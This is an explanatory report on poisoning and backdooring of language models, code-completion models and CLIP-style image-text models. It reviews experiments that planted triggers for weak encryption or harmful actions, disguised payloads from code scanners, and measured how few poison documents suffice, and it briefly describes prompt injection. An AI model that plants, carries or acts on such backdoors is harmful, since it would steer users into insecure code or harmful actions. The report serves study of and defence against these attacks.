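# Why poisoning of language models and code-completion models works in experiments but is rarely observed in practice

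## What is poisoning, and what would count as a real case?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places or alters data that developers will later use to train a machine-learning model, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025). This report covers three newer targets, all trained on more data than any group of people could read: language models, which write text and hold conversations; code-completion models, which continue a programmer's file; and contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions.

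### How a language model learns

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Over a very large amount of text, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and any other regularity in the data. The training procedure does not check who wrote a page or why.

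Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and it uses a huge quantity of raw internet text, much of it poor. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. NIST outlines a typical sequence in which developers first train the model on a small set of well-written answers, then collect human comparisons between answers, and finally use those comparisons to reward the model for better answers. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and developers control that data far more closely.

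A chat model goes through both pretraining and post-training. A code-completion model in its simplest form needs little post-training, because continuing a file from the cursor is already a next-token task. It learns mainly from public source code, and its prompt is whatever the programmer has open. A behavior planted in such a model can go straight into a program that somebody runs, whereas in a chat model it would first have to survive post-training. Many current programming tools are agents built on post-trained models, so the distinction is less clear for them.

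Pretraining text comes largely from the open web, including personal sites and blogs, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers also use ready-made snapshots of sites such as English Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Image-text datasets often come as lists of links with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and each person who uses it has to download the images from the linked sites.

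### An invented example

Suppose a gardener wants chatbots to recite verse about snails whenever anyone mentions a copper watering can. She publishes 200 web pages that begin with ordinary gardening advice and switch to a poem about snails right after the words "copper watering can". A crawler later copies her pages along with a billion others, and a company pretrains a model on the collection. The phrase is so rare that most pages containing it are hers, so the model becomes likely to produce snail verse after those words. Its other behavior is much the same as it would have been without her pages.

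The company post-trains the model, tests it and finds nothing odd, because none of its tests involve a copper watering can. Later, a user who asks how to clean one gets a poem, while a user who asks about a plastic can gets sensible advice.

The gardener's 200 pages are poison documents. The phrase is the trigger and the poem is the payload. The learned link between them is a backdoor, which makes the model produce the payload only when the trigger is in the input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, rather than malicious code that executes, so a scan for malicious code would miss it.

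The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data, here 200 pages in a billion, or 0.00002%. If the company doubles its collection, the rate halves, but the gardener's workload stays the same. Researchers long assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a roughly constant number, about 250 documents, was enough across models of very different sizes.

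Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allows. Suppose the poem appears in one answer out of five. The success rate is 20% if each test allows one attempt, but 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if each test allows ten independent attempts and one poem is enough. A careful attacker also wants the backdoor to stay inactive without the trigger, so Souly and colleagues tested inputs without the trigger and inputs with a phrase that resembled it. In the gardener's case, such a phrase might be "copper watering jug".

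### Three aims

The gardener planted a backdoor, but poisoning can have other goals. She could have filled her pages with scrambled sentences to try to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that a developer can usually spot it because the model's ordinary test scores fall. It is also unlikely to work against a model trained on web-scale data, because large neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise and the web already contains plenty of it.

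She could instead have tried to change the model's answers on one subject, for instance by writing many pages claiming that snails avoid lettuce. NIST calls this targeted poisoning. It needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about snails and lettuce will see the result. The attack is still hard to recognize, because two hundred pages with the same false claim may come from a poisoner or from mistaken gardeners, and a model trained on them will learn the claim either way.

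By contrast, few people will ever see a backdoor in action, but those who do will find it hard to mistake for an honest error. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. An attacker who wants answers that the model normally refuses can type the trigger themselves. One who wants to harm other users has to hide it in something the model will process, or choose a phrase that the victims use anyway, as the gardener did. If that phrase is very common, it is in effect a subject, and the backdoor differs little from targeted poisoning.

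An attack can also combine these aims. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor degraded the model by making it produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the work, suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages.

### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Much of what news reports call poisoning happens after training or doesn't involve the victim's training at all. In retrieval poisoning, the gardener publishes a single page about snails and waits for a chatbot with a search function to find and repeat it. In prompt injection, she hides an instruction on the page for any AI system that reads it to answer in verse. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. She can also make a doctored checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved set of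 weights, by downloading a model whose weights are public, training it on snail poems and uploading the result for others to use.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where the effect is stored | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data that a developer will train on | The developer's model | Retraining, or sometimes further training |
| Retrieval poisoning | Pages that a finished model finds by searching | The pages | Deleting the pages or excluding them from search |
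| Prompt injection | Content that a finished model reads while working | The content | Deleting or filtering the content |
| Doctored checkpoint | The weights themselves | The uploaded copy | Deleting that copy |

Researchers do not agree on what "poisoning" means either. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls the term underspecified. Some researchers use it only for attacks in which the victim trains on altered data, while others also include attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over. The review calls the first kind data poisoning and the second model poisoning. This report uses "poisoning" only for the first kind and calls a model trained by the attacker a "doctored checkpoint". *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article on attacks against coding agents,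 also names poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints separately.

Press coverage often blurs the distinction. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese report whose headline says that the cost of AI poisoning is frighteningly low, covers an experiment by the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) adds that ten malicious training examples were enough, and that the method exploits trust in model repositories such as Hugging Face. A victim would have to download the altered model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration for the security company Aisle, Mada similarly trained a backdoor into each of five open-weight models. These experiments show that a model can carry a backdoor and still seem normal. But the experimenters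 ran the training themselves, so their results are not evidence that a stranger could put a backdoor into someone else's model by publishing web pages.

Tampering with post-training data fits the definition of poisoning, but it requires access that an ordinary web user lacks, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) emphasises. A contractor who writes sample answers for a developer might have that access. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but add that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have studied planting text on the web.

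### A large literature and no known attack

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described an "exceptionally vast literature" on poisoning, with hundreds of papers on its effects, its stealth and the defences against it, yet they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In the slides for *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, a field that covers many attacks besides poisoning, and "almost no 'real' attacks".

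Carlini and colleagues' explanation was that researchers had skipped a step. Many papers assumed that the attacker could already modify the training data, and then studied what would follow. Few had asked whether an attacker could get the data in, so Carlini and colleagues set out to answer that question.

They also looked for past attacks in which someone bought an expired web domain that an image dataset still linked to and swapped the pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million images, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of the images and found one that had changed both its owner and its pictures. The new owner was a domain-name speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. They found no case in the much larger LAION-400M, though they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.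 The search is decent evidence that this method was not in wide use, but it could not have found poison planted by other means.

The 2023 claim was about web-scale datasets. Poisoning has happened elsewhere, and NIST lists three documented incidents. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. And someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could feed them directly and hope to see results soon. An attacker who plants a web page to poison a language model's pretraining data has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and can't be sure the page was included.

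### Four tests for a real case

Candidates have appeared since 2023, and people have called very different things poisoning. A full case of poisoning in the wild, meaning outside experiments and in a model that people actually use, has to pass four tests:

1. Intent: someone planted the data on purpose to influence a model.
2. Entry: the data entered the model's training set.
3. Effect: the data changed the behaviour of the deployed model.
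4. Benefit: the change served the planter's aim.

The domain speculator shows why intent needs its own test. Anyone who downloaded Conceptual Captions after the sale would have received advertisements in place of the original pictures, but nobody had put them there to influence a model. Similarly, when a scam address turns up in a model's answers, fraudsters may have published it to cheat human readers. Outsiders can often investigate intent, since domain registrations and edit histories are public and some people who plant text announce what they are doing. Intent is hard to establish when the text would be worth publishing for human readers anyway.

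Entry is the hardest test for outsiders to check. If a dataset is open, they can search it for the planted document. But developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, and finding a page on the web, or even in a public crawl, does not show that it passed a company's filtering. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, especially a model that recites distinctive wording from the planted page. Recitation is evidence of entry only if web search is off, because a chatbot can also recite a page it has just retrieved.

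Anyone with access to a model can look for an effect by asking it questions. Attributing the effect to particular documents requires comparing the model with one trained without them. Experimenters train such models, and a company could in principle do the same, at great expense. For a backdoor, a cheaper comparison is to ask the same question with and without the trigger, but this requires knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor.

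Benefit depends on what the person who planted the data wanted, so outsiders can judge it only as well as they can judge intent. Benefit is still a separate condition. If the gardener's pages had only taught the model that copper watering cans attract snails, she would have changed a deployed model on purpose without getting the poem she wanted.

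## How were code-completion and image-text models poisoned in experiments?

An experiment passes two of the four tests by design, because the researchers plant the data on purpose and put it into the training set themselves. They only have to measure its effect on the model. Experiments from 2020 onwards showed that a small amount of poisoned data can have a large effect on code-completion and image-text models.

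### Steering programmers towards weak encryption

Programmers often have to choose between a safe option and an unsafe one that look almost alike. For example, a program that encrypts data must name an encryption mode. One mode, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see patterns in the data. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tried to make code-completion models suggest ECB whenever a programmer had to choose a mode. They also tried to make models suggest an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections, and a setting that makes password-based encryption easier to crack.

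The researchers attacked GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on source code, and Pythia, a design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The training data came from 2,800 popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For most attacks, the researchers inserted a line with the unsafe choice into copies of 800 ordinary files, then trained the models on the whole collection. They assumed that the attacker could add files to projects used for training, but had no access to the training process or to anything the victim typed.

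After poisoning, GPT-2's first suggestion was ECB in 100% of test files, up from 0%. It was the obsolete protocol in 91%, up from 2%, and the weak password setting in 77%, up from 1%. Pythia never ranked ECB first, but it ranked the obsolete protocol first in about 40% of files. Neither model became less accurate overall.

The high numbers for GPT-2 are partly due to the choice of payload. Even without poison, each of the three unsafe options was among the model's top five suggestions in more than 90% of tests, because real programmers make these mistakes. The poison only had to move an error the model already suggested up the list, which is easier than teaching it something new.

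In NIST's terms, this was targeted poisoning. Schuster and colleagues also built a backdoor against the developers of a single project. The trigger was text that appeared near the top of most of the project's files and almost nowhere else, such as an unusual comment or the name of an internal module. Poison files with the trigger contained the unsafe choice, and matching files without it contained the safe one.

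For GPT-2 this took 6,000 files. ECB was the first suggestion in 50% of the targeted projects' files, but also in 22% of other files. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model themselves, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset of poison files, the figures were 74% and 0.3%. That version of the attack produces a doctored checkpoint, and the comparison shows that an attacker who controls only the data can target projects much less precisely.

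### Hiding the poison from code scanners

Schuster and colleagues did little to disguise their poison files. A developer could run a static analysis tool, which checks source code for known weaknesses without running it, and remove the files it flags before training. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) recreated the attack with a different weakness, and an existing scanner rule caught every poison file. The paper then introduced two attacks designed to get past such filters.

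The simpler one, COVERT, puts the entire poison file inside a docstring, which is text that documents Python code. Scanners usually skip docstrings because this text doesn't execute, but language models are still trained on it. A developer could still search the docstrings for the payload. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, avoids this by never including the full payload.

The attack teaches the model to copy a word from earlier in a file. Suppose the attacker wants the model to write "open the red door" without publishing that phrase. The attacker publishes one file that mentions blue paint and later says "open the blue door", another with green paint and a green door, and so on, but never uses red. The model learns to put the color from the earlier line in front of "door", so when a victim's file mentions red paint, the model writes "open the red door". In the experiment, the missing word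 was one that programmers' files often contain anyway. For one weakness, it appeared in a standard line near the top of 98% of the relevant files.

The researchers tested both attacks, along with the undisguised version, on CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison documents, made up of 16 copies each of ten originals. The payloads covered four common security weaknesses, with 40 test prompts for each. The researchers counted a test as a success if the payload appeared at least once in 10 attempts, or at least once in 50.

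| Attack | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 10 attempts, training set doubled | 10 attempts, 2.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 41.9% | 56.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| COVERT | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely reduced the average success rate, while hiding part of the payload halved it at ten attempts. Results varied a lot between payloads. The attacks did worst with a payload that occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the researchers had collected, and best with payloads that were already fairly common. One of these common payloads was a flaw that can expose files outside a permitted folder, and the unpoisoned model already produced it in 12.5% of tests with ten attempts.

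More training also weakened the attacks, to the researchers' surprise. On that same flaw, TrojanPuzzle succeeded 52.5% of the time after two passes over the data but only 17.5% after ten. An attacker who plants files on GitHub can't control how many passes the developer makes.

Some developers strip comments before training, which removes poison hidden in docstrings. Even if the poison gets through, the model suggests the payload as ordinary code, which a scanner can flag before the programmer uses it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, built an attack called CodeBreaker to solve both problems. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the payload so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the scanners' rules. A program scores each rewrite by how many scanners it evades and how little it differs from the original, and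 GPT-4 then rewrites the best ones again. The researchers checked the results against five scanners. They then disguised the payload further, until GPT-4 no longer found the weakness when reviewing the code. Because the model learns the disguised payload, it also suggests the payload in that form.

Yan and colleagues again used 160 poison documents among 80,000 files and the smallest CodeGen model, with a comment in the programmer's file as the trigger. After one pass over the data, the payload disguised to evade GPT-4 appeared at least once in ten attempts for 23 of 40 prompts, or 58%. It appeared in 185 of 400 suggestions with the trigger and 1 of 400 without it. The 185 came from at most 23 prompts, whereas independent attempts with a 46% chance each would have produced the payload at least once for nearly every prompt. The backdoor worked about eight times in ten on some prompts and never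 on the others, so more attempts would not have helped much.

A programmer is unlikely to type the attacker's comment by accident. When the researchers used a common line of code as the trigger instead, the payload appeared for 22 of 40 prompts with the trigger, but also for 12 of 40 without it. When they used no explicit trigger and relied on the surrounding code, CodeBreaker succeeded in about 40% of tests, even with 50 attempts per test.

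They also had ten programmers, six with security experience, complete a task with the poisoned model to see whether people would accept its suggestions. The programmers did not know the purpose of the study. Nine accepted at least one of two payloads unchanged, and the tenth made small edits that left the payload in place. Ten people are too few to estimate the acceptance rate reliably, but the result suggests that human review would not stop most of these payloads.

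### How false captions move an image

Contrastive image-text models learn to match images with captions rather than to predict text, so an attacker can't poison them by repeating a bad continuation. CLIP, the best-known example, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space, and the other does the same for a caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a photo, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one closest to the photo's embedding. An attacker who can move the photo's embedding can therefore change its label.

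During training, the model processes a batch of image-caption pairs at a time. For image aᵢ with its own caption bᵢ, the contrastive loss is:

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the stated caption, and training adjusts both networks to raise it. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. CLIP also runs the calculation in the other direction, from each caption to all the images in the batch, and averages the two losses.

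For example, a batch might contain a photo of a dog and three captions, about a dog, a basketball and a teapot. If the photo's similarities to the captions are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1, the three exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, which add up to 25.5. If the dataset pairs the photo with the dog caption, the probability of that caption is 20.1/25.5, or 79%, and the loss is 0.24. If an attacker has paired the photo with the basketball caption, the probability of that caption is 2.7/25.5, or 11%, and the loss is 2.24.

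Training pulls a photo and its given caption together with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to that pair. This value is 0.21 for the true caption and 0.89 for the false one, so the pull is about four times as strong for the false caption. A model that has already learned what dogs look like therefore changes little when it sees another correct caption, but it changes a lot in response to a false one, until it has fitted that caption. If the photo appears nowhere else in the data, no true caption counteracts the false one.

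The attack can still fail, because the model can also reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the photo's without moving the photo's. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) dealt with this by pairing the same photo with several different captions about the false label. The model could move all of those captions' embeddings, but moving the one photo's embedding is simpler.

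### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, the dataset of three million images in which the domain speculator's advertisements later turned up. They assumed that the attacker could add a few captioned images but couldn't control how people later used the model. In the targeted attack, they chose a photo and one of 1,000 labels at random. With three poisoned image-caption pairs in the training data, the model gave the photo the chosen label 40% of the time. They trained 32 models to measure this rate, and each test was a single classification.

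For the backdoor, the researchers pasted a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image onto many different pictures and gave them captions about the target label. The pictures had little in common except the patch, so the model learned to associate the patch with the label. With 300 of these captioned pictures in the training data, or 0.01% of the total, the model gave the target label to new pictures with the patch about 50% of the time. Earlier backdoor attacks on image classifiers that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average.

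The trigger also has to be the right strength, according to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Contrastive training uses no labels, so the model has to associate the poisoned examples with one another through the trigger and with the target class through their ordinary content. If the trigger is too faint, the model doesn't link the poisoned examples to one another, and if it is too prominent, the model ignores the content that links them to the target class.

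*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, stresses that such a backdoor distorts the embedding space as well as the final choice of label. Other software that uses the embeddings could therefore inherit the backdoor. But Carlini and Terzis found that a separate classifier trained on a poisoned model's embeddings could be unaffected by a backdoor that worked on the original model.

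The researchers also varied the size of the model and the dataset. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million reliably did. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or three million. With 75, it did not weaken until the dataset reached a million images.

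### What the experiments left out

None of these researchers tested whether an outsider could get the poison into a developer's dataset. Schuster and colleagues argued that it was plausible because developers tend to pick GitHub repositories by their number of stars, 600 stars were enough to reach the top 5,000 Python repositories, and some websites sell stars. Carlini and Terzis pointed out that nobody reviews web-scraped captions by hand, and that faint noise is enough to get a repeated image past a filter for exact duplicates. These arguments were reasonable but untested, and the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains came later. Carlini and Terzis wrote that their attacks "can not be used to attack any system that exists right now", and that, as far as they knew, nobody yet used such classifiers for security-critical work.

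The main TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker experiments put all the poison into fine-tuning, where it made up one file in 500, and measured success straight afterwards. This is a fair model of a company adapting an existing model with code from GitHub, but not of an attack on the pretraining of a widely used assistant, where the same files would be a far smaller share of the data and developers would train the model further afterwards. Aghakhani and colleagues tested further training on clean data as a defence, though for only one weakness. They removed some neurons that clean code rarely activated, then made ten passes over 10,000 clean files. With ten attempts per test, the success rate of the undisguised attack fell from 80% to 55% and that of TrojanPuzzle from 55% to 25%, so the defence weakened the poison without removing it. Schuster and colleagues and Carlini and Terzis poisoned the main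 training run, but their runs were tiny by current standards; training GPT-2 took about 12 hours on one graphics card. Researchers have since poisoned the pretraining of language models too, including in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

The code papers describe their poison as 0.2% of the data. In a collection of a billion files, that would be two million files, more than most attackers could plant unnoticed. The attack is only practical at that scale if the number of poison documents matters more than their share, and the early evidence on this was mixed. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the training set while keeping the same 160 poison files, and the attack worked almost as well. They also tripled the training set in tests on one weakness. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poison images worked about equally well across a 60-fold range of dataset sizes, but 75 did not. Their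 targeted attack also succeeded only 20% of the time with 15 poison images in a different dataset of 15 million, half the rate it achieved with three in three million, although the share was the same.

The reported success rates also favor the attacker. A programmer usually sees one suggestion or a handful, not 50. TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker each tested three settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the highest rate. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model and can test the attack beforehand. The attackers in the code papers don't need to know the model's design, but their success still depends on the number of training passes, which they can't see or set.

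### Newer code models

Two studies from 2026 extend this work to more recent models. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that an attacker can't put a special phrase into a stranger's code by using the code's formatting as the trigger. Many projects run a program that automatically sets spacing and line breaks in a fixed style, so programmers supply the trigger without knowing it. With one attempt per test, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder produced a chosen weakness in 95% of prompts in the trigger style and 3% of other prompts. On randomly chosen real programs in the trigger style, the rate was 47% for that weakness and 1% for another.

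This largely answers the objection about triggers, but it does so by giving the attacker more control over training. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model on thousands of specially made examples, half of them poisoned, and then persuades people to download the resulting checkpoint.

The closest thing to a replication is *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), led by Shenao Yan, who also led the CodeBreaker work. The researchers needed poisoned models to test a detector, so they recreated the undisguised attack, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker on three newer model families (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2). They trained 84 poisoned models with about seven billion parameters each, and six larger ones with up to 34 billion. The poisoning evidently worked, because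 82 of the 84 smaller models, when given ordinary code followed by the payload's first token, continued the payload consistently enough for the detector to reconstruct it.

The attacks are therefore not limited to small models from 2020 to 2022. But the new experiments do not suggest that the attacks are easier or more realistic, because the researchers again poisoned fine-tuning data, and they poisoned 1% to 5% of it, which is 5 to 25 times the share in the earlier studies.

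GPT-5 recognized some of the disguised CodeBreaker payloads that GPT-4 had missed. A developer can rescan data they have already copied with a better model before the next training run, and the attacker can't revise the poison files in that copy.

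## How many poison documents does a language model need?

The old assumption was that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues poisoned in a 2024 experiment. This made large models look safe, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the model's weights). A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the data would have to write over 20 times as much text to poison the larger model.

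Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They found that 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, were enough. The table shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
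| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models of these four sizes from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the data. They trained each configuration with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

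Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary public document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which read as gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. Many other payloads, such as vulnerable code, are hard to measure reliably until the model has had further training.

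For the largest model, 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens is 416,000 tokens, or about 1,660 per document. The paper gives 420,000 and 1,680, and the difference comes from rounding the percentage. Both per-document figures are about twice what the recipe for the documents would suggest, possibly because the models' own tokenizer splits random strings into more pieces.

To measure the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text. The result is an average over all the excerpts, not an attack success rate, which would be the share of excerpts on which the attack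 worked.

With 100 poison documents, no model learned the backdoor. With 250 or 500, models of all four sizes did. By the end of training, the effect was weakest in the smallest model with 250 documents, where the trigger raised perplexity by about 240. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

Anthropic's charts also show when the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 poison documents, perplexity began to climb after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had seen about 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, the two largest models reached this point after 55% to 60% of training, or about 140 to 150 poison documents, and the smallest model needed nearly 190. A threshold between 100 and 200 documents would explain why 100 were never enough.

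In the main comparison, the larger models also trained on more clean data, so their greater ability to learn from few examples could have hidden the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poison documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

### Order and density

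Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so the researchers tested other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. (It is unrelated to the code-completion model of the same name that Schuster and colleagues poisoned.) They also changed the payload, so that the model would switch from English to German after the trigger. To make a poison document, they inserted the trigger into an ordinary text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

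Each training batch held 1,024 texts, and the model adjusted its weights once per batch. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned. The attack success rate, counted over single continuations, depended mainly on how many poison documents the model had seen. The spacing of the poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poison to learn the backdoor when poison made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

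Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoning a model takes a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned data. A batch with 500 poison documents still produces only one adjustment, so most of those documents would be wasted. They did not test this hypothesis separately. If it is correct, a real attacker would waste few documents, because a few hundred of them in a web-scale dataset would rarely land in the same batch.

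The researchers also tested whether the timing of the poison matters. They took checkpoints from about 25%, 50% and 99% through Pythia's original training and trained each on ten batches of pure poison at the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each weight adjustment). All three learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean data as the first. Four full batches contain about 4,100 documents, far more than 250, but produce only four weight adjustments. An attacker therefore needs a nearly constant number of documents only when the payload and the training method stay the same.

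### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For every poison example they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poison examples needed. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

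attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poison examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the dataset, the larger one would take about 3,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact values mean little. The weak dependence on n is still clear from the data.

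They then used OpenAI's public interface to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poison examples to pass an 80% success rate. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the size of the dataset. With the smallest dataset, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poison examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outside attacker can't choose the learning rate and usually doesn't know it.

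The order of the training examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The attack on Llama worked best when the poison examples were spread evenly. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed largely erased the backdoor. When they all came last, 100 were enough to implant a backdoor but 20 were not, even though 20 could implant one at the start. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but suggested that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a state where the backdoor is harder to learn. If the learning rate fell steadily during the run, as it often does in practice, poison at the end had little effect.

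Two years earlier, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had reported success with about 100 poison examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each described in words. The researchers wanted the model to classify any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive, even insults and bad reviews. They took negative texts with the character's name, labeled them positive and added them to five of the ten training datasets. They then tested the model on 13 other classification tasks. With 100 poison examples, a model with three billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned the character.

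Human reviewers can easily spot false labels, so the researchers also tried an attack with only correct ones. They looked for positive texts that repeated the character's name and that a language model was likely to misclassify as negative. With 100 of these, the model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%.

The 100 poison examples made up 2% of the training data, because the ten datasets had only about 500 examples each, and the model saw each example ten times. With two passes instead of ten, the attack with false labels succeeded only 21.4% of the time. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poison examples mattered more than their share.

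In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, and found that the variety of poisoned tasks mattered as well as the number of poison examples. Scores on new tasks fell by more than 40 points when 756 poison examples were spread over 36 training tasks, but by only 10.6 points when the same number were confined to two. That was barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the researchers inserted the trigger phrase into its test questions.

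*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) did vary the poisoned and clean data separately. The study fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times to take an extra, harmful action on a user's computer once the system date reached a certain year. The backdoor counted as installed if the model took the action in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples reached this level, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 examples. Increasing the clean data did not prevent the backdoor.

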